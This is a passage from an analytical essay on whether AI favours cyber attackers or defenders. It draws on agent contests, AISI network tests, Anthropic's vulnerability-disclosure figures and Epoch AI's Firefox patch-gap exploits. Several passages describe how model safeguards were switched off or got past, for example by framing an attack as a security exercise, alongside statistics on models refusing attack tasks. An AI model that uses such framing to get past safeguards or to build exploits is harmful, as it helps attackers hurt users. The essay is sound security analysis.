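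The contest was also small and short. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, only one team gained full control of an opponent's machine, and people sometimes had to step in when agents got stuck. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt it. The most useful finding is probably the fall from 54 to 24 percent, because it measures the difference between fixing a flaw and fixing it without breaking anything else.

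### Searching without an opponent

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested only defense in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help to find and patch vulnerabilities planted in 54 million lines of open-source code. Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted vulnerabilities (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent), at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them.

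These scores combine the finalists' results, so each system did worse than the total. Together, the finalists patched 80 percent of the planted vulnerabilities they found. In the illustrative model of repeated search and repair, a tool raises the share of flaws that attackers and defenders each find from 50 to 77 percent. It makes users safer in the first round only if defenders get more than 79 percent of the flaws they find fixed in time. The finalists' patch rate was barely above that threshold, and it doesn't account for whether users would install the patches.

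The 2025 final is out of date as a measure of how much AI can find. In a speech reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that large vendors were fixing hundreds in a single update. People and older tools found some of these, but Horne credited AI with making both finding and fixing faster than ever.

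### What more computing buys

The balance also depends on how much each side gains from spending more. If attacks improve steadily with more computing power and defense does not, cheaper computing will favor attackers even when everyone has the same model.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested this with two sets of tasks. The attack tasks were 39 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which an agent had to get past some protection to retrieve a hidden string. In the defensive tasks, an agent had to search a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about a website defacement and a ransomware infection. The agent software was the same for both sets, apart from the tools it could use.

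Kassianik and colleagues then took the finished runs and worked out what each model would have scored if every attempt had stopped at 80 cents, instead of the usual limit of $2.10:

| Model | Attack puzzles, $0.80 → full budget | Investigation, $0.80 → full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

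A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, had an attack budget of only 75 cents, so its result says nothing about spending more.

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that investigation does not improve with spending the way attack does, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. GPT-5.5 shows the reverse pattern, and Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on investigations because it already scored 91.3 percent at the lower budget. A fairer comparison is the share of remaining failures that the extra spending eliminated. This was 42 percent on attacks and 30 percent on investigations for Opus 4.8, and 31 and 27 percent for GPT-5.5. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash shows a wide gap, with 43 percent on attacks and none on investigations. Doubling DeepSeek's investigation budget to $4.20 in a separate run added less than one point.

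Memorization may also distort the investigation scores. The logs and questions have been public since 2017, and Opus 4.8 got half the points from the questions alone, without logs or other tools, while GPT-5.5 got 55 percent. A model can recall a memorized answer at almost no cost, so a test full of such answers will make extra spending look useless.

The paper attributes the difference to how the agents spend the money. On attack puzzles, a larger budget gives an agent more chances to recover from a false start. In an investigation, the agent has often already overlooked the important log entry and spends the extra money on searches that don't lead back to it.

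### Knowing when it has worked

A more general explanation is that attackers can easily check their results. Martin (2026) reports this argument from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and automated tools do well with such a clear signal. Defensive work often has no equally clear test of success.

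Suppose an attack method works one time in ten and failure has no consequences. An attacker's AI agent can keep trying until it succeeds, and it can detect when it has. A defender with 20 candidate firewall rules can't test them this way, because a week without a breach after installing one might only mean that nobody attacked. To prove the defense complete, the defender would have to rule out every way in, including those nobody has thought of.

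This argument applies to some defensive work much more than to the rest. A volunteer looking for flaws in a shared image library gets the same clear signal as an attacker, since an input that crashes the program demonstrates a flaw. Patches are harder to check, because a patched program can handle the original input and pass its ordinary tests while a slightly different input still triggers the flaw. The attacker's advantage is therefore smallest in finding flaws in shared code, where a defender's work protects the most strangers, and largest in running a network day to day.

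It also can't fully explain the results in *Beyond Success Rate*. Agents in the investigation test learned when an answer was wrong and received a hint, with some points deducted, so they had a signal to work with.

Like CNAS, Chismon points out that a defender's mistakes damage the defender's own systems. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defender down. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts. For riskier uses, the NCSC suggests considering how far-reaching, predictable and reversible an action is. Companies that can afford to keep a copy of their systems can also test changes there first.

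### A hardened network with nobody watching

The contest between copies of Claude Sonnet 4 is a poor guide to what attackers can do with the models of late 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation of a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder network, Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy had stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

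AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
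| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help, formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

The task was easier than a real attack with the public version of either model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that a setup error gave the models an advantage at the start. The network also had no security team watching it. AISI had acknowledged that its earlier simulations lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that they did not penalize a model for setting off alerts.

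The test's most important limitation for comparing the two sides is that it has no defenders. It measures how well a model attacks a network that stays as its designers left it, but not how much the same model could help people defend that network, so it cannot show which side gains more.

As a rough calculation, suppose a security team has a 5 percent chance each hour of noticing an intruder and removing it. A 42.6-hour attack then succeeds 11 percent of the time, a 15.4-hour attack 45 percent, and a 5.3-hour attack 76 percent. If AI monitoring raises the hourly chance to 20 percent, the 15.4-hour attack succeeds 3 percent of the time. Faster models therefore help attackers even if they are no better at finding a way in, but better monitoring can cancel much of that gain. The real effect is uncertain, partly because models that have to avoid alerts may work more slowly.

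The same result can also help a network's owner. If $168 of computing is enough to find a way into a carefully built network, the owner can spend a similar amount to find it before an attacker does. The owner then has to close it, and AISI's test did not measure what that costs.

### Should defenders have attack tools?

Companies have long paid people to break into their systems and report how they did it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders now need AI agents for this work. Its premise is that the need for skilled labor used to limit attackers. If a tailored break-in at a small dental practice takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time and yields $2,000, nobody will bother. But if an agent can make an attempt for $5, the attacker breaks even when one attempt in 400 succeeds.

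Small organizations can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack. Zhuo and colleagues argue that ordinary vulnerability detection finds flaws without predicting how attackers will use them. If a scan of a medical practice's systems lists 300 weaknesses and the practice's technician has time to fix ten this month, an agent that reaches patient records through three of them shows the technician which to fix first.

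They add that developers' safeguards do little against attackers who run open-weight models. In Kassianik and colleagues' results, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, while DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none and solved 86 percent. Someone testing their own network with Fable 5 would have got no help, while an attacker with DeepSeek's model would have had little trouble.

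Verifying who the user is may solve part of this problem. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the attack puzzles rose from 9 to 87 percent. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the whole change to verification, because the second run came later and other things may have changed. Still, the result suggests that a developer can give known defenders much of a model's attacking ability without giving it to everyone.

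The obvious objection to giving defenders attack tools is that attackers can use them too. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that this has already happened. According to the NCSC, attackers have caused incidents at organizations in several sectors using agent software "originally designed for red teaming" (authorized practice attacks), which they combined with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC considers the wide availability of this software a main reason attacks have become cheaper and faster.

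But the NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the incidents. Many victims could probably have found the same weaknesses by running the same software first. Making the software available therefore helps owners who test their systems, but leaves those who don't worse off than if it had never been available. Unlike a patch to a shared library, a test of one company's network does little to protect companies that never test their own.

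Zhuo and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers confine offensive agents to audited simulations and use what the agents learn to train other agents that can only defend. This would keep the strongest attack agents away from criminals for a while, but the dental practice needs to know about the weaknesses in its own network, which a simulation elsewhere may not contain. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own argument that access controls fail because models leak or other people rebuild them. If that is right, confinement would at best delay criminals' access. The paper makes a good case that defenders need these tools, but its case for giving them to everybody is much weaker.

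### Outside the laboratory

All these comparisons are probably too favorable to defenders, because old equipment is hard to update or replace. In the contest, a defending agent could change anything on its machine immediately. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates the software, and it has to schedule any change around patients. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a press release on the agency's annual report, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed to AI that can find longstanding weaknesses. A better model can find such weaknesses for defenders too, but it doesn't make the machines easier to replace.

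Staffing favors attackers too. Each defending agent in the contest had one machine to protect and no other work. Someone with forty machines and a help desk to run has to read the agent's findings, decide which ones to believe and choose when to restart the server. The cost figures from Kassianik and colleagues leave out analysts' time and the cost of collecting and storing the logs. For a small organization, these expenses could easily exceed the few cents or dollars that the model costs.

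Detection, however, favors defenders. The NCSC says that the agent software now popular with attackers is noisy and easy to spot, though later versions may be stealthier. A network with good monitoring could therefore do considerably better than the one in AISI's test. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, from Alias Robotics, the company behind the contest software, describes newer simulations in which AI attackers face AI defenders that respond as the attack unfolds. Such tests could measure much more directly what each side gains from the same model.

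These experiments also leave out legal risk, because every attacker had permission. Suppose each $5 attempt on the dental practice carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid. That adds $50 to the expected cost of an attempt and raises the break-even success rate from 0.25 to 2.75 percent. An attacker in a country that tolerates such crime can ignore the extra cost, but a well-meaning stranger often can't, since testing someone else's network without permission is a crime in many countries. The volunteer can freely check the image library's code but would need the dentist's consent before trying to break into the practice.

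## How many vulnerabilities have defenders found with AI, and how many were fixed?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly at the time. After one month, the members of this program, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

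Fixes at these companies protect many people who have never used Mythos, including everyone who updates Firefox. But the total of 10,000 is the number of vulnerabilities found, and only Mozilla's figure is for vulnerabilities fixed. In May, Anthropic was withholding most of the details until users had installed the patches. Anthropic publishes much more about a second effort, in which it searches open-source code itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers.

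### From candidate to patch

Each finding in that search starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges whether it is real and how severe, and writes a report for the maintainers. By November 2, the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and judged 6,009 (94.2 percent) valid, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

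Only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 without outside review, sometimes at their request. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of these reports and released patches for 629.

One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a free cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would look genuine. The maintainers' patch protects every device that receives it.

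The dashboard's first totals date from May 22. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied them to a security mailing list the next day, which makes a comparison possible:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
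| Patched share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The remediation rate doubled in just over five months, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while the number of known patches grew by about 3 a day.

The 94.2 percent applies only to the reviewed candidates, which are not a random sample of the 37,966 because Anthropic sends the ones that look most serious for review first. Its definition of a valid finding also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code.

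The models also overrate severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 percent of these to be real but only 62.4 percent to be high or critical. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, later compared the model's ratings with the maintainers' in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Of the findings that both had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3 percent as high or critical.

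### Why most reports have no known patch

Anthropic's policy in 2026 gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. In May, most reports were less than 90 days old, and new reports have continued to lower the patched share since then. Following one batch of reports over time would give a better estimate of how many flaws maintainers eventually repair. The totals don't allow this, but they do give an upper limit. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 reports sent by May 22, only 39 percent of those reports would have had a known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports were probably duplicates, and if a quarter were, the limit rises to 53 percent. The real share must be lower, since some of the patches fixed flaws that Anthropic reported after May. So the 90-day window explains part of the low rate, but probably not most of it.

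Some fixes are also missing from the count because maintainers often ship them without announcing them, leaving Anthropic to search for the changes with Claude. Other reports will never lead to a security patch because they do not describe a vulnerability. If maintainers rejected half of the 3,225 unreviewed reports, the patched share of all remaining reports would be 18 percent instead of 12.

Anthropic wrote in May that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. That figure is probably too low because it can only include bugs that already had a patch, and in a program a few months old, slower repairs would not be finished yet.

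Open-source software therefore seems well short of the illustrative model's minimum, which is that more than half of the vulnerabilities defenders find must be fixed in time. Repeated rounds would improve the result, and attackers did not have Mythos Preview while maintainers worked through the first reports.

Users also have to install a patch before it protects them, and according to the dashboard, its count does not measure how many have done so. The free data-transfer software curl runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to AISLE (2026), a startup that searches code for vulnerabilities with AI. Most people have curl inside some other product, so they can't install the patch until the product's maker adopts it, and some makers stay on old versions for years. For the October release, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, also had to add the fixes to three older versions, which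 took 55 separate patches, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*.

### Do the numbers add up?

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote one of the 2017 rediscovery studies, was an early doubter. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found it strange that Anthropic reported so many serious flaws and almost no patches, suspected "something fishy about the data", and objected that the company was asking people to trust it without giving details. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs Anthropic had reported to them.

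Known patches of all severities later rose from 97 to 629, and the dashboard now names many of the flaws, including some in widely used software such as OpenSSL, nginx and the Linux kernel. Anthropic also publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it releases the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint, so Anthropic can't secretly change a finding after publishing its fingerprint. But a fingerprint doesn't show that a finding is real or serious, and outsiders still can't examine most of the unpatched reports.

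VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed in the November ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. It calls this a "staggering failure" compared with 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair, because maintainers can't fix what nobody has reported to them, and Anthropic had reported fewer than one candidate in seven.

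The figure of 217 is also probably too low. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic's work, and such records are usually published with a fix. Some may come from outside the open-source search, so they don't confirm the dashboard's figure of 629. The ledger may lag behind, since it gained 15 fixes between VulnCheck's September and November reviews while the dashboard gained 208.

VulnCheck also asks how the share of valid findings could rise from 91.4 to 94.2 percent while duplicates accumulated in the ledger, where it counted more than 1,600. Part of the answer is that Anthropic counts a duplicate as valid, since the flaw is real. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for August 26, when the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates and confirmed 4,576. By November, the number reviewed had grown by 1,368 and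 the number confirmed by 1,433. New reviews alone can't add more confirmed findings than there were reviews, so Anthropic must also have revised some of its earlier results. In its notes on the November update, Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many reports because they duplicated its other findings, but it does not explain the revisions to earlier results.

In June, VulnCheck's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported that ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws remained unpublished past the deadline and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

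Two of VulnCheck's other figures are weaker evidence against the value of these discoveries than they seem. The 442 CVE records are about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026, but that share doesn't reflect how many people use the affected software. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442, which could mean that the flaws were unimportant or that the patches arrived in time.

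The patch count is the most useful number on the dashboard, because each patch required maintainers to decide that a report deserved a change to their code. It supports the modest claim that, in about half a year, one company's search led to several hundred fixes in software that other people use for free.

### Companies repair their own code faster

Vulnerabilities were fixed much faster when the code's owners looked for them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic began offering business customers Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and proposes fixes. In three weeks, customers using the tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, compared with about 23 a week for Anthropic's open-source reports between May and November. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according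 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

Anthropic attributes the difference to the fact that a company's engineers can fix their own code as soon as they see a flaw, while a flaw in open-source code must first be reported privately to a maintainer, who is often a volunteer. The comparison is weak evidence about repair rates, since Anthropic does not say how many flaws its customers found or how serious they were. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that AI helps far more with code whose owner pays for the repair. This is a problem for the externality argument, because it means repairs have been slowest in shared code, where each one would protect the most third parties.

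Other AI developers also help secure open-source code. Google has for years run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds open-source programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes them crash. Google DeepMind built CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes patches for them, and announced in October 2025 that open-source projects had received 72 security fixes from it in six months. That is far fewer than Anthropic's 5,087 reports, but a finished fix leaves the maintainer much less to do than a report does. OpenAI also has a program for defenders, called Daybreak.

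### Did this take a restricted model?

These flaws would be evidence for giving strong models to selected defenders first if only Mythos Preview could have found them. If public models could have found them too, many more people could have done the same work. The large rise at Mozilla does not show which is true, because the company may have searched harder in addition to using a better model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. On about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Compared with the 2025 average, 21 large organizations had 142 percent more high- and critical-severity CVE records in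 April and 262 percent more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the rise could reflect more searching rather than an improved ability to find flaws.

Several people have tried to find Mythos Preview's bugs with other models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that AISLE gave a range of smaller models the pieces of code containing Mythos Preview's showcase bugs, and many recognized the problems. That is much easier than searching a whole program, because somebody has already picked out the few lines that matter. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a harder test, in which none of three leading commercial models and two open-source ones found two of the bugs without hints that nearly gave away the answer. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, by a penetration tester, adds that in AISLE's follow-up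 test, its small models rediscovered only the simpler of two bugs.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a programmer's post on the blog I've done some things, tested models on nine bugs found by Mythos. For each bug, the models got the file that contained it and the rest of the program, but no hint about what was wrong. The best models that completed the test found four of the nine. One of them was a version of Gemma 4, which anyone can download. It had a few extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing, while the other models had one attempt at each bug. An attacker or defender could run a cheap model many times, so the test probably understates what public models can find.

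It also starts from bugs that Mythos is known to have found, so Mythos was bound to score nine out of nine. A fair comparison would include bugs that other tools found and Mythos missed. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* comes closer for one type of web flaw, which lets a user see someone else's records by changing a number in the request. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 by share of known flaws found, and an open-weight model did better for $4.29 a run. But Mythos was searching for many kinds of flaws at once, and Semgrep scored Mythos's answers by a different method.

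curl is a useful natural test because so many people have searched its code. In May, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities there, and the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, called the fuss about the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The single confirmed finding probably does not mean that earlier tools had already found nearly everything, because curl published 18 vulnerabilities in a single release in June. AISLE had found six of them, including the oldest security flaw ever reported in curl, so at least that one was already there when Mythos Preview searched the code. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reports that AISLE's total had reached 35 by October, more than any other group or person has found in curl, and credits the company's skilled staff as well as its tools.

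Anthropic then found a high-severity flaw in curl that all these searches had missed. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, gives this as his reason for accepting more scans from the company. Different searchers evidently still find different flaws, even in one of the world's most thoroughly checked programs.

Defenders using AI also find many of the same flaws. By September, Garrity had counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic sees rediscovery increasing as models improve (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). This strengthens the case for searching and reporting, because an attacker is also likely to find a flaw that several defenders have found.

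Public models could probably have found a large share of these flaws, though not the hardest ones at the same cost. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. Cloudflare also considered it a real step forward, especially in combining several small flaws into a working attack, which shows a defender that the small flaws need fixing. These advantages save human time. If checking a report takes two hours, a person spends four hours per real flaw with a tool that is right half the time, and about 2.2 hours with one that is right nine times out of ten.

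### What the reports cost maintainers

AI reports were at first mostly a nuisance for maintainers. People confidently described flaws that did not exist, hoping for a bounty or credit. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, complained about these reports for more than a year and ended curl's bounty program on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, but later returned to the platform, according to Heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* (2026).

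Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that false reports have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026, although every one of the hundreds of reports that curl received in the preceding months involved AI. Most of the reports are accurate, and many include a working demonstration of the problem. Producing a demonstration used to be the hard part of a reporter's job and now takes "a prompt or two". Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the same change from poor reports to good ones, and cites a message on a Linux kernel mailing list as an example.

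Good reports take more work than bad ones because somebody has to act on them. Over one weekend in October and the days after it, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each takes an hour to read, test and answer, that is more than a full-time job before anyone writes a fix. curl's October release had already set a project record with 24 published vulnerabilities, in a six-week cycle instead of the usual eight weeks. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need more time to design patches.

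Making it easy to search for vulnerabilities therefore has a negative externality as well as a positive one. The person who runs the model spends a few minutes and may get public credit, while the maintainer spends an afternoon on the resulting report. Users gain far more than the maintainer loses if the report reveals a flaw that attackers would have used, but a report of something that would never happen in practice wastes the maintainer's time and may delay a more important repair.

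Anthropic's unreviewed reports to curl show how often this happens. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which scans important open-source projects for free and sends the findings straight to maintainers who sign up. On November 5, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
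| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The quality was otherwise high, and 41 of the 45 reports identified a real defect. But the maintainers had to read nine reports for each vulnerability they confirmed, and no user had ever run into most of the defects. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, though more often a person had to work out the fix. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still open, and Stenberg was thinking about leaving the program if the findings stayed this trivial.

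VulnCheck overstates how much this result contradicts the 94.2 percent on Anthropic's dashboard. That figure covers findings that outside firms had reviewed, starting with those that looked serious, whereas the model itself rated 44 of these 45 as low severity. Curl's maintainers have also become stricter about what they call a vulnerability. Still, the result shows how much work the outside firms had been doing for maintainers.

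Curl can't really ignore minor flaws, because if it refuses to issue a CVE record for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue one. So since October 26, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only high and critical ones remain private. Over 90 percent of the reports in recent years were low or medium severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls this part of a "survival strategy" and admits that it gives attackers slightly more time to use the minor flaws before a fix is out.

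From January 2027, Anthropic will also shorten its deadlines, giving maintainers 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, because it no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for 90 days. It recognizes that this may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will include a patch or workaround where possible and agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. The new deadlines don't apply to unreviewed findings such as those from OSS Scanner.

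The Linux kernel project, with its thousand patches in a month, can handle more reports because many of its developers work for large technology companies. Most open-source projects have a much smaller workforce. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, which excludes those that most need help. Some projects may soon have no maintainers. The current team behind Mbed TLS, a widely used encryption library, will stop work on it in April 2027. Stenberg, who does not link the decision to AI reports, doubts that a new team will take over by then, and curl may have to drop support for the library.

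## Do patches reach users before attackers can use them?

A patch protects the people who install it but puts everyone else at greater risk, because maintainers can't remove a flaw without revealing where it was. Suppose an image library copies pictures into memory without checking their size, and a new version rejects pictures above a certain size. Anyone who compares the two versions will notice the new check and can infer that oversized pictures cause trouble in the old one.

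Turning a patch into an exploit used to be slow, specialized work, which gave defenders time to update, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. AI models can now do much of this work in hours.

### Repair, release and installation

A newly discovered flaw remains dangerous through three delays. The repair delay lasts until somebody writes a patch. Attackers have no patch to study during this time, so they must find the flaw themselves or get hold of the report. People who find flaws customarily give vendors up to 90 days before going public, a practice that Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, made popular. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's argument that the assumptions behind this practice no longer hold, including that the finder is probably the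 only person who has spotted the flaw. Most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects seem to be unpatched, since Anthropic knew of patches for only about an eighth of them by November 2.

The release delay lasts from when a patch is written until users can get a version that contains it. Open-source projects often add the patch to their public code before releasing that version, so attackers can read the patch before ordinary users can install it. The installation delay lasts from the release until a given user updates.

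The patch gap is the time between when a patch becomes public and when it reaches users. For open-source software, it usually includes both the delay before the patched version is released and the delay before users install it, while for closed software it includes only the installation delay. A careful user can install updates the day they come out but cannot shorten the release delay.

### An open-weight model against six versions of Firefox

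Epoch AI tested how much an attacker could do during Firefox's release delay (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026.

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German report on the study. For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave GLM 5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public by the day of release. They told it to look for fixes not yet in the released version. Without further help, the model had to work out which code changes concerned security and which flaws it could exploit.

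An attack succeeded if it produced a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor doing anything except opening the page. A real attacker could steal saved passwords or login cookies this way. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. It had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took about 12 hours. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a computing cost of roughly $1,000 per version.

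Six versions in 40 days is one every 6.7 days on average, so an attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would still have had almost five days before the next version came out.

The $1,000 excludes most of the research cost. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, which comes to about $17,000 for each of six versions. A criminal group could afford that to attack a browser with 200 million users, and later attacks would cost less because the group could reuse the setup.

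Epoch AI spent about as much on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, but they failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure does show that a model able to exploit one browser's fixes cheaply can't necessarily do the same with another's.

The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished vulnerability. The flaw from the patch gap gave GLM 5.3 limited control of the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it away from the visitor's files. The model used the unpublished flaw to get past those protections. Fixing either flaw would have broken this attack, so the patch gap was only part of the problem. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. The researchers expect the fix to make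 similar attacks at least substantially harder.

KIberblick adds that the model found this second flaw again, without help, in every attempt. Human searchers found the same flaws much less often in the 2017 studies of rediscovery. If runs of the same model keep finding the same flaw, a defender who runs it has a good chance of finding what an attacker with that model would find. Mozilla or any volunteer could have run such a search once GLM 5.3 was available. Epoch AI's report is an example of the positive externality, since the resulting fix protects every Firefox user who updates.

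No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, interfered with the experiment. The researchers' actions looked just like a real attacker's, except that they had presented the task as a security exercise, which a criminal could also do.

Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defense. Their experiment can't settle that question because it measured what an attacker could do with the fixes, not how many flaws defenders could remove with the same model.

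### Closed code offers less protection than it used to

Attackers can study the fixes in a Windows update even though Microsoft keeps the source code private. They can compare the compiled programs before and after the update, and AI models are getting better at turning compiled programs back into readable code.

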